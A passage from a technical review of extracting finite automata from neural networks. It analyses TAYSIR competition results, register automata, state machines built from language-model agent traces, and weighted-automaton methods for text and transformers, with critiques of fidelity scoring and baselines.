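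Eyraud and colleagues regard tasks 1.2 to 1.7 as solved. Extraction was also quick, since Mayr and colleagues needed less than three minutes for each. (Garat, da Silva and Iturbide (2024), in *Analysis, Evaluation and Improvement of Active Regular Inference Algorithms for Neural Sequence*, a thesis by three members of that team, list the same times in minutes but label them as seconds.)

Solving a task meant copying the network, and some of the copies cannot be the true machine. On task 1.2, the network is 99.8% accurate, so it gets about 200 of the 100,000 test strings wrong. Both teams' automata agree with it on every string, so they repeat all of these mistakes, assuming the organisers measured the network's accuracy on the strings they used for scoring. Tasks 1.2 and 1.4 also suggest that some automata differ from the true machine, because the two networks were trained on the same language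 but led to automata of different sizes. Unlike the grammar 3 network that needed thousands of states, these networks make errors that a small automaton can reproduce, at least on the test strings.

The naming scheme that van der Poel and colleagues describe suggests that the language of Task 1.7 consists of all strings over 64 letters that do not contain aaaa. Recognising this language takes five states, but both teams matched the network, a small transformer, with two-state automata.

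L* sent 129 queries to Mayr and colleagues' program, the number it needs for the empty string, 64 single letters and 64 two-letter strings. None of these is long enough to contain aaaa, so a network that had learned the language would accept them all, and L* would propose a one-state automaton. L* instead proposed two states before receiving any counterexample, so the transformer must classify some single letter differently from the empty string. MLRegTest's training strings have at least 20 symbols, which may be why the transformer misclassifies such short ones. If the name has the expected meaning, the test strings are also unrepresentative of the language, since a two-state automaton classifies almost all of them correctly.

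### The 18-state machine and the unsolved task 1.1

For task 1.6, Muškardin and colleagues found an automaton with 18 states that disagreed with the network on only two test strings. A stronger search then found many counterexamples, which made the automaton grow substantially. They suspect that the network learned a regular language but fails to generalise to all strings.

Mayr and colleagues' two-state automaton for the same network made fewer errors on the test set, only one. It had passed a PAC test with the error bound and failure probability both set to 1%, which takes about 530 strings by the usual formula, all of them 22 symbols long. Neither the PAC test nor the 100,000 hidden strings could show that two states are far too few for the network's language, or that 18 are also too few.

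On task 1.1, no team came close to copying the network perfectly. Muškardin and colleagues had an error of 12% with 200 states and 7.5% with 7,708. Their report prints these as 0.12% and 0.075% because it adds a percent sign to fractions, but the organisers' table confirms the 7.5%. The larger automaton agreed with the network on the whole validation set, so its errors appear only on strings outside it. Mayr and colleagues ended with five times as many states and a slightly higher error.

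The winners thought that this network might behave like a context-free language, a class that includes languages no DFA can recognise, such as nested brackets. However, the target language is regular, and no language in MLRegTest needs more than 613 states. If the network's 99.8% accuracy was measured on the scoring strings, the target's DFA disagrees with the network on about 0.2% of them and would have beaten every entry.

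The teams may have missed it because L* builds much of its automaton from short strings, while the network was trained only on longer ones. The thousands of states in the extracted automaton may reproduce the network's erratic outputs on strings that the test set does not contain. This would be easy to check, because the organisers have published the network and the test strings.

### Enzymes and context-free languages

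Tasks 1.8 and 1.11 use real proteins from the Swiss-Prot database. Each protein is a string over 25 symbols, labelled by whether it is an enzyme. Nicolas Buton, who prepared the data, grouped similar proteins and put each group into only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a network gains little by memorising close relatives. Tasks 1.9 and 1.10 come from Omphalos, an earlier competition that used languages generated by artificial context-free grammars.

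Eyraud and colleagues do not report the constant baseline for these tasks, but readers can work it out from their results. Mayr and colleagues report that their best entry for task 1.8 rejected every string. Its error was 32.69795%, exactly the same as that of the organisers' extractor and kawa_yo's entry.

On the other tasks, some pairs of surrogates have errors that add up to 100%, as they would if the two always gave opposite answers. On task 1.9, the organisers' extractor has an error of 92.7416% and kawa_yo has 7.2584%. On task 1.11, their errors are 71.00964% and 28.99036% respectively. The simplest explanation is that one of them accepted everything and the other rejected everything. On task 1.10, both have an error of 6.80216%, while Hakimi, Benyacoub and Ouzineb (2023), in *Exploring a Hybrid Approach of Hidden Markov Model and Gaussian Mixture Model*, have 93.19784%. Running times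 support this explanation. Kawa_yo's entries for tasks 1.8 to 1.11 took 0.023 to 0.025 milliseconds, while its entries for the other tasks took at least 0.032.

The error rates also reveal the size of the test sets, because they are whole multiples of 1/2,411 for the Omphalos tasks and 1/4,774 for the enzyme tasks. This turns the rates into counts of disagreements:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Test strings | Constant answer | Muškardin | Mayr |
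|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 (enzymes) | 73.0% | 4,774 | 1,561 (32.7%) | 1,560 (32.7%) | 1,561 (32.7%) |
| 1.9 (Omphalos) | 63.9% | 2,411 | 175 (7.3%) | 18 (0.7%) | 74 (3.1%) |
| 1.10 (Omphalos) | 64.7% | 2,411 | 164 (6.8%) | 36 (1.5%) | 126 (5.2%) |
| 1.11 (enzymes) | 59.8% | 4,774 | 1,384 (29.0%) | 40 (0.8%) | 105 (2.2%) |

On task 1.9, the winners' automaton reaches a fidelity of 99.3%, but always giving the network's more common answer would already reach 92.7%. The network gives the rarer answer to 175 test strings. The automaton makes 18 errors in total, so it still agrees with the network on at least 157 of those 175 strings, or 90%. The same calculation gives at least 78% for task 1.10 and 97% for task 1.11, which makes the result on task 1.11 the most convincing of the three.

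The smaller automata were more faithful. The winners limited their extractions to 200, 1,500 and 500 rounds of an algorithm that needs n rounds for an automaton with n states, so their automata had roughly that many states. The automata of Mayr and colleagues had 33,700, 18,300 and 16,000 states after runs of 18 to 21 hours, and made more errors on every task. Mayr and colleagues had stopped L* before it finished and built each automaton from the answers collected so far. This is direct evidence against judging an unfinished extraction by its size, although the two teams also used different algorithms and searched for counterexamples differently.

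The scoring formula hid part of this progress. On tasks 1.9 and 1.10, Mayr and colleagues' automata made fewer errors than kawa_yo's submission, which apparently gave the same answer for every input, but they ranked lower because they used more memory and time.

### Faithful copies of poor networks

The three networks that the winners copied well classify only 60% to 65% of the test strings correctly, so faithful copies can hardly do better. The automaton for task 1.11 classifies between 59% and 61% of the proteins correctly, which makes it too inaccurate to be useful for identifying enzymes. By Zhou's distinction, this low accuracy does not matter if the goal is to understand the network, and the automaton could even help explain why the network performs so poorly.

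It is less clear that these networks are worth explaining. The network for task 1.10 is 65% accurate, but it gives the same answer to 93% of the strings. Always giving that answer would be between 58% and 71% accurate, so the network may have learned little about the language beyond which answer is more common.

Task 1.8 uses the same enzyme data as task 1.11 but a different, more accurate network. The winners beat the constant answer by one protein, which could easily be luck after many submissions. They found no meaningful structure, and stopping the extraction at different points did not help. Mayr and colleagues report that their automata became larger and less faithful the longer the extraction ran.

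The teams could copy only one of the two enzyme networks, the one that was worse at recognising enzymes. It may rely on a simple cue that an automaton with a few hundred states can track, while the other may use information spread across the protein. This is a guess based on one network of each kind. The difference could also come from their design, since the network for task 1.8 is a GRU and the other is an LSTM. The result is still a reason not to assume that extraction will work on a good network because it achieved high fidelity on a weak one.

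### Squared error on string probabilities

In Track 2, the probability a network assigns to a whole string is the product of its probabilities for each next symbol and for stopping at the end. The error is the average squared difference between the network's probability and the surrogate's. The manual gives a scaling factor C of one million to make the figures readable.

This measure gives long strings almost no weight. If every step has a probability of 1/10, a three-step string has a probability of 10^−3 and a 20-step string has a probability of 10^−20. A surrogate that assigns 0 to both has a squared error of 10^−6 on the first and 10^−40 on the second. Its probability for the long string could also be wrong by a factor of a million without visibly affecting its score.

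The winners sorted the probabilities of the validation strings, divided them into 10 to 200 groups and learned an automaton whose states each output the average of one group. The automata had 55 to 1,412 states. Eyraud and colleagues write that the team won every task in this track, although their table puts Mayr and colleagues first on task 2.8.

On tasks 2.7 and 2.9, which use biological sequences, both teams had a scaled error of 0 to seven decimal places. Mayr and colleagues' automata had 5 and 39 states, and neither had passed the team's own PAC test. Their scaled error on the validation strings for task 2.7 was 8 × 10^−34, which corresponds to a typical error of 3 × 10^−20 in the probability. A surrogate that outputs 0 for every string might do as well, but neither the organisers nor the two teams report this baseline.

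The measure can also change enormously with the sample. Mayr and colleagues' automaton for task 2.2 had a scaled error of 6,170 on the validation strings and 0.0086 on the test strings. A few short, likely strings in the validation set probably account for most of the difference. Comparing log probabilities or next-symbol predictions would give long strings more weight.

### Later use of the archive

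In June 2023, the organisers released the networks, datasets and scoring scripts on the competition's website, TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, and said they hoped researchers would use them to compare extraction methods.

Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, extracted automata from the ten language models in Track 2. Their algorithm needs only the probabilities of whole strings and builds an automaton with a probability on each transition. The extracted automata had 10 to 91 states, fewer than the winners' on every task, and Baumgartner and Verwer describe the errors as very low.

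They compare these errors only with the winners' results, and two of the figures they copied are wrong because the winners' report gives the overall score instead of the error for tasks 2.1 and 2.2. The new automata compare less favourably with the organisers' baseline extractor. If the organisers scaled all errors by a million, as the manual states, the new automata have a higher error than the baseline on six of the ten tasks, and on task 2.10 it is about 100 times as high.

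Baumgartner and Verwer's equivalence check is also easy to pass. It accepts an automaton whose probabilities are within 0.0001 of the network's on 10,000 random strings. The probabilities of all possible strings add up to at most 1, so no more than 10,000 strings can have a probability above 0.0001. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are 160,000 strings of length four alone. An automaton that gives every string a probability of 0 would therefore be within the tolerance on at least 93.75% of these, and on an even larger share of longer strings.

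## Sequence data with no known automaton

Most real sequence data look quite different from the languages in the experiments so far. The benchmark automata are small, often with only two symbols in their alphabets. The target languages are nearly always regular, so a correct automaton is certain to exist, and the researchers know it in advance. The networks usually make almost no mistakes on ordinary test strings. Each of these differences could make extraction look more successful than it would be on text, sensor readings or event logs.

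### In defence of small benchmarks

The main argument for using known automata is that only they allow exact scoring. Wang and colleagues chose the Tomita grammars for this reason. The advantage is clearest when an extraction goes wrong. Suppose an automaton extracted from a sentiment classifier accepts a review that the network rejects. The network may have learned an odd rule, the extraction may have merged two states by mistake, or the network's behaviour may have no small finite-state description. With a Tomita grammar, the researcher can compare both answers with the true machine and see which is wrong. Vafa and colleagues likewise needed the real street map to find the faults in the networks they had trained on taxi routes.

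Wang and colleagues add that grammars 1, 2 and 7 resemble real problems in which positive cases are rare.

A small target also doesn't guarantee a simple network, as the 3,945-state automaton for grammar 3 showed. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in language models. Twelve pretrained models predicted the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol from each. Every process had four hidden states and an alphabet of two, four or eight symbols. As the language models read more symbols, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knew the process. But across 75 such processes, none of the known algorithms tested matched the models' predictions in every case, so knowing the source did not reveal how the models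 made them.

### Register automata for number sequences

A finite automaton cannot check whether a sequence of arbitrary numbers is increasing, because it would have to store the previous number exactly. A register automaton can, because it stores numbers from the sequence in a few registers. Its transitions compare the current number with the stored ones or with constants. To check that a sequence is increasing, it keeps the previous number in one register and rejects as soon as the current number is not larger.

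*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents RAExc, a program that searches for such automata. It makes random changes to a candidate and tends to keep those that improve its score on labelled examples. The October 2026 version tests RAExc on 18 artificial languages and one real dataset. Seven of the languages are variants of the Tomita grammars, and the others are patterns in number sequences, such as "two peaks". The real dataset is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each image is converted to a sequence of the average brightness of each row, and the task is to decide whether the digit is a 1.

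Hong and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on every benchmark. They publish the accuracy of the networks and of the automata on the true labels, not their agreement with each other. If both scores come from the same test sequences, the bounds used earlier for the Tomita comparisons give a range for the agreement:

| Benchmark | Accuracy of the networks | Accuracy of the automaton | Implied agreement |
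|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of the 18 artificial languages | 97.8–100% | 99.4–100% | At least 97.3% |
| Variant of grammar 5 | 100% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| MNIST | 98.5% and 98.6% | 95.4% | 93.9–96.9% |

Agreement is lower on MNIST than on all but one of the artificial languages, although the difference may be small. However, RAExc apparently learned these automata from the true labels rather than extracting them from the networks, since there is one automaton for each benchmark instead of one for each network. The table therefore mostly shows how well a small automaton can fit the data.

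RAExc's lowest score is on a variant of a Tomita grammar. Two other learning programs found automata with 100% accuracy for this language, so the low score is due to RAExc's search, which got stuck on a poor candidate. For MNIST, RAExc's automaton has four states and one register, and a second program reached 94.1% with the same limits. The errors there can't be attributed to the search, because it is not known whether a more accurate automaton of that size exists.

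The experiments that extract automata from the networks work in rounds. RAExc draws 600 new sequences and allows at most 30 disagreements between the automaton and the network. For each sequence on which they agree, it looks for a similar sequence that the automaton classifies differently. If the network's classification also changes, the run ends and RAExc reports that the network is unstable. Otherwise, the similar sequence is a counterexample, and RAExc uses it to improve the automaton in the next round.

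Hong and colleagues ran this procedure on every network with five definitions of "similar", which makes 190 runs:

| Result | Artificial languages (180 runs) | MNIST (10 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton accepted | 36 | 2 |
| Network unstable | 137 | 5 |
| No result after ten rounds | 7 (4%) | 3 (30%) |

The accepted automata agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the sequences, with a median of 99.6%. RAExc accepts only automata that reach 95%, so the minimum means little. The other 152 runs have no agreement figures. The higher share of MNIST runs without a result fits the criticism of small benchmarks, but it comes from only two networks.

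An unstable network can still be a good one. Dynamic time warping, one of the five definitions, ignores repeated numbers, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 2, 3 as identical. Only the first is strictly increasing, so a correct network must classify them differently.

The guarantee for an accepted automaton also weakens over repeated rounds. In a single round, the chance of accepting an automaton whose true agreement is below 90% is at most 5%, but over ten rounds this bound rises to 50%. Hong and colleagues explain how to correct for this with about 460 more sequences per round, but their experiments used 600.

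### Finite-state machines from agent traces

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a search function or a code editor. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds finite-state machines from twelve public collections of recorded runs, called traces. The method first replaces each message in a trace with a label for the activity, such as "search" or "edit". The machine has a start state and one state for each activity. It has a transition from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in the traces, but the method drops most transitions that occurred only once.

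Suppose an agent often produces the trace "user, search, edit, search, execute". The machine has five states. From "search" it can go to "edit" or "execute", but from "edit" it can only return to "search". It therefore accepts "user, search, execute", which was never recorded, and rejects "user, edit, execute".

Cho and colleagues score a machine by its replay fitness:

fitness = (number of steps the machine can follow) / (number of steps in the trace),

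averaged over all traces. On traces held back from construction, the machines scored between 0.997 and 1.000, with 7 to 43 states.

The construction always gives one more state than there are activities, so the collections, which have 6 to 42 activities, produce machines with 7 to 43 states. The number of activities depends on how the researchers label the messages. For the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues sorted 175 commands into seven categories and combined these with message types, which gave 24 activities and 25 states. When they recorded only the sender of each message, there were two activities, and the resulting three-state machine had a fitness of 1.000. The machines are not necessarily minimal, because minimisation would merge the states of any two activities with the same possible successors.

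Fitness falls when a machine forbids a step that occurred, but not when it allows steps that would never occur. A one-state machine that allows every step therefore scores 1.000. EDSM, an established state-merging method, produced this machine on all ten collections for which Cho and colleagues list its results. EDSM needs examples of invalid traces to determine which states not to merge, and recorded runs contain none.

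A machine can have perfect fitness without capturing the rule behind the traces. Tomita grammar 4, for example, accepts only strings without 000. Traces from this grammar would still contain the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The construction would permit all four, so its three-state machine would accept every string, including 000, and its fitness would be 1.000. The construction can miss any rule that depends on more than the previous activity in the same way.

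The average can also hide failures. A machine that followed the first 86 steps of every 87-step trace and failed at the last one would have a fitness of 0.989 but accept no complete trace.

Cho and colleagues therefore also test whether their machines reject random sequences of activities, real traces in shuffled order, and real traces with one small change.

| Machine | States | Fitness | Shuffled traces rejected | One activity replaced | One activity deleted |
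|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25 | 0.999 | 99.95% | 87% | 97% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 25 | 1.000 | 99.98% | 100% | 84% |
| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 43 | 1.000 | 100% | 77% | 61% |
| One state that permits everything | 1 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The machines for all the collections in this test rejected every random trace, which clearly separates them from the machine that permits everything. But long random traces are easy to reject, because one forbidden pair of consecutive activities is enough. SWE-agent's traces average 87 steps, and a machine that forbade just one successor after each of the 24 activities would reject 97% of random traces of that length.

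Small changes to a trace make a harder test, like the adversarial pairs in MLRegTest, but the results are difficult to interpret. MLRegTest can use the true machine to check whether an edited string still belongs to the language, but there is no known machine here to check whether an agent could have produced the altered trace. Deleting a step, for example, may leave a normal run that the extracted machine should accept.

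The machines also describe recorded behaviour rather than a network. The traces include messages from users and tools, and a fixed set of recordings cannot be queried on new inputs. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, a single machine built from the traces of four language models replayed each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the behaviour more than the model does. But the shared machine contains the common transitions of all four models, so it would score well even if they behaved quite differently. Machines built from one model's traces provide better evidence, with an average fitness of 0.962 to 0.990 on the other models' traces.

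An incomplete machine can still be useful. Cho and colleagues used theirs to predict which runs would fail. Fitness alone predicted failure no better than chance, but other features, such as how often a run visited each state and how unusual its transitions were, worked much better. The predictions ranked a failed run and a successful one correctly about 94% of the time on tau2-bench telecom and 80% on SWE-agent, where simpler statistics such as trace length and activity counts reached 72%.

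This kind of test doesn't require a known automaton, but its scores should be compared with a baseline. A simple monitor that stopped SWE-agent runs when they kept repeating themselves reached an F-score of 0.904. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. Cho and colleagues report this baseline and use ranking as the fairer measure. The monitor's ranking score was 0.66, where chance is 0.5.

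### Text classifiers and large vocabularies

Agent traces have a few dozen labels, but text has thousands of different words. An automaton with 20 states and a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 200,000 transitions. L* would need at least one query for each of them, and Wang and colleagues conclude that query learning cannot scale to large alphabets. Methods that learn from observed hidden states instead lack data for many transitions. A training set with 100,000 words of running text can cover at most half of the 200,000, and in practice covers far fewer because common words recur.

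*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (2022) addresses these missing transitions. A weighted automaton has a number on every transition, so each word σ has a matrix E_σ of weights between states. The automaton scores a sentence by multiplying the matrices of its words:

score(w₁…w_n) = λ · E_{w₁} · … · E_{w_n} · μ,

where λ contains the starting weights and μ the final ones.

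According to a later paper, *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), the method first creates additional sentences from the training set to observe more transitions. It runs the network on all of them and records the predicted class probabilities after every word. It then groups similar predictions into states and sets the weights by counting how often each word leads from one state to another.

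Grouping by predictions can lose context. A sentiment classifier might give "the film is" and "the film is not" the same 50% chance of being a positive review, so the method would put both in the same state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem they need separate states, because the continuation "good" should have opposite effects on them. The method therefore adjusts the matrices to retain more context. The 2022 paper reports better agreement with the network than earlier methods on two language tasks.

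High agreement on text would need to be compared with a stricter baseline than a constant answer. One such baseline is a weighted automaton with one state, which gives each word a fixed weight and multiplies the weights together. It ignores word order, but counting positive and negative words often works fairly well for sentiment. If a larger automaton agrees with the network no more often than the one-state automaton does, its additional states explain nothing about how the network handles order.

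Other methods for text keep an ordinary automaton. *AdaAX* (2022) builds a DFA whose states come from the network's hidden states, to help users follow the network's decisions. *Learning with Interpretable Structure* (2018) learns automata from gated networks, finds states with recognisable meanings in text classification, and concludes that the automaton is more trustworthy than the network it came from. By Zhou's distinction, this conclusion supports replacing the network but is not evidence of fidelity, because an automaton can be more reliable than the network only where the two differ.

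### A proposal for transformers

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a way to turn a transformer into a weighted automaton. Their theory covers one attention layer, which computes a weighted average of vectors for all the tokens so far. They show that a recurrent network can compute this average step by step if it keeps a running average and the total weight. Their printed formula divides by the total weight twice, but omitting the final division fixes it. But the weights depend on the last token, so the network must know that token from the start or keep a separate average for each possible last token.

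The automaton comes from a table called a Hankel matrix. It has a row for every possible beginning p of a string and a column for every possible ending s, and each entry is the model's output on the combined string ps. For parity, the matrix has only two distinct rows, one for every p with an even number of 1s and one for every p with an odd number. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is therefore 2. In general, the rank equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton for the function. The method fills in the table up to a chosen length, approximates it by a matrix of low rank and reads off the weights.

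The table grows exponentially with the maximum length of the beginnings and endings. With two symbols and a maximum length of 10, it has about 4 million entries, which is easy to handle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, it has about 6 × 10^18 entries.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not implemented or evaluated the method on real transformers because of the resources it requires. Their paper contains theorems and algorithms but no experiments, so it is not yet evidence that automata can describe language models. It also describes a statistical test that should accept an automaton if its distance from the model is below a threshold and reject it if the distance is above. No finite sample can separate distances just below the threshold from those just above it, so the test can work only if there is a gap between the distances it must accept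 and those it must reject. The Tomita grammars would be a practical place to try the method first because the table for two symbols is so small.

### How far the criticism holds

Tests on small automata make extraction look faster than it would be on larger ones. Hong and colleagues tested RAExc on languages of increasing sequences of a fixed length, whose automata need one more state than that length. From 20 states on, the search reached its 30-minute limit, although the automata it had found by then were still 94.7–98.4% accurate.

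The objection to tiny alphabets is stronger. Cho and colleagues reduced long messages to at most 42 labels, and Hong and colleagues reduced each image to the average brightness of its rows. Both simplified the data before extraction, so their results depend as much on the choice of labels or averages as on the extraction method. An informative experiment would keep the network fixed and measure how fidelity changes as the vocabulary grows.

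Regular targets are less restrictive than they seem. As Wang and colleagues point out, a DFA can recognise any language with a finite alphabet and a limit on string length, and real inputs always have some limit. But the DFA can be very large. To recognise palindromes of exactly 20 binary symbols, for example, it must distinguish all 1,024 possible first halves. The small benchmarks depend on there being a compact automaton, and for text or images nobody knows in advance whether there is one.

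Near-perfect networks are a weakness in a benchmark because they make it hard to tell fidelity from accuracy. Using real data does not always solve this, since the MNIST networks were also at least 98.5% accurate. Researchers can also solve it without real data, by stopping training early or adding wrong labels on a Tomita grammar. By contrast, in the TAYSIR enzyme tasks, the teams copied the weaker network well and the better one hardly at all.

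Knowing the answer in advance is a problem mainly when it influences the extraction. For example, a researcher who knows that the target has five states can try different numbers of clusters and stop when five states appear. TAYSIR avoided this by hiding the target languages from the teams. A benchmark can therefore use its true automaton for scoring without showing it to the people who run the extraction.
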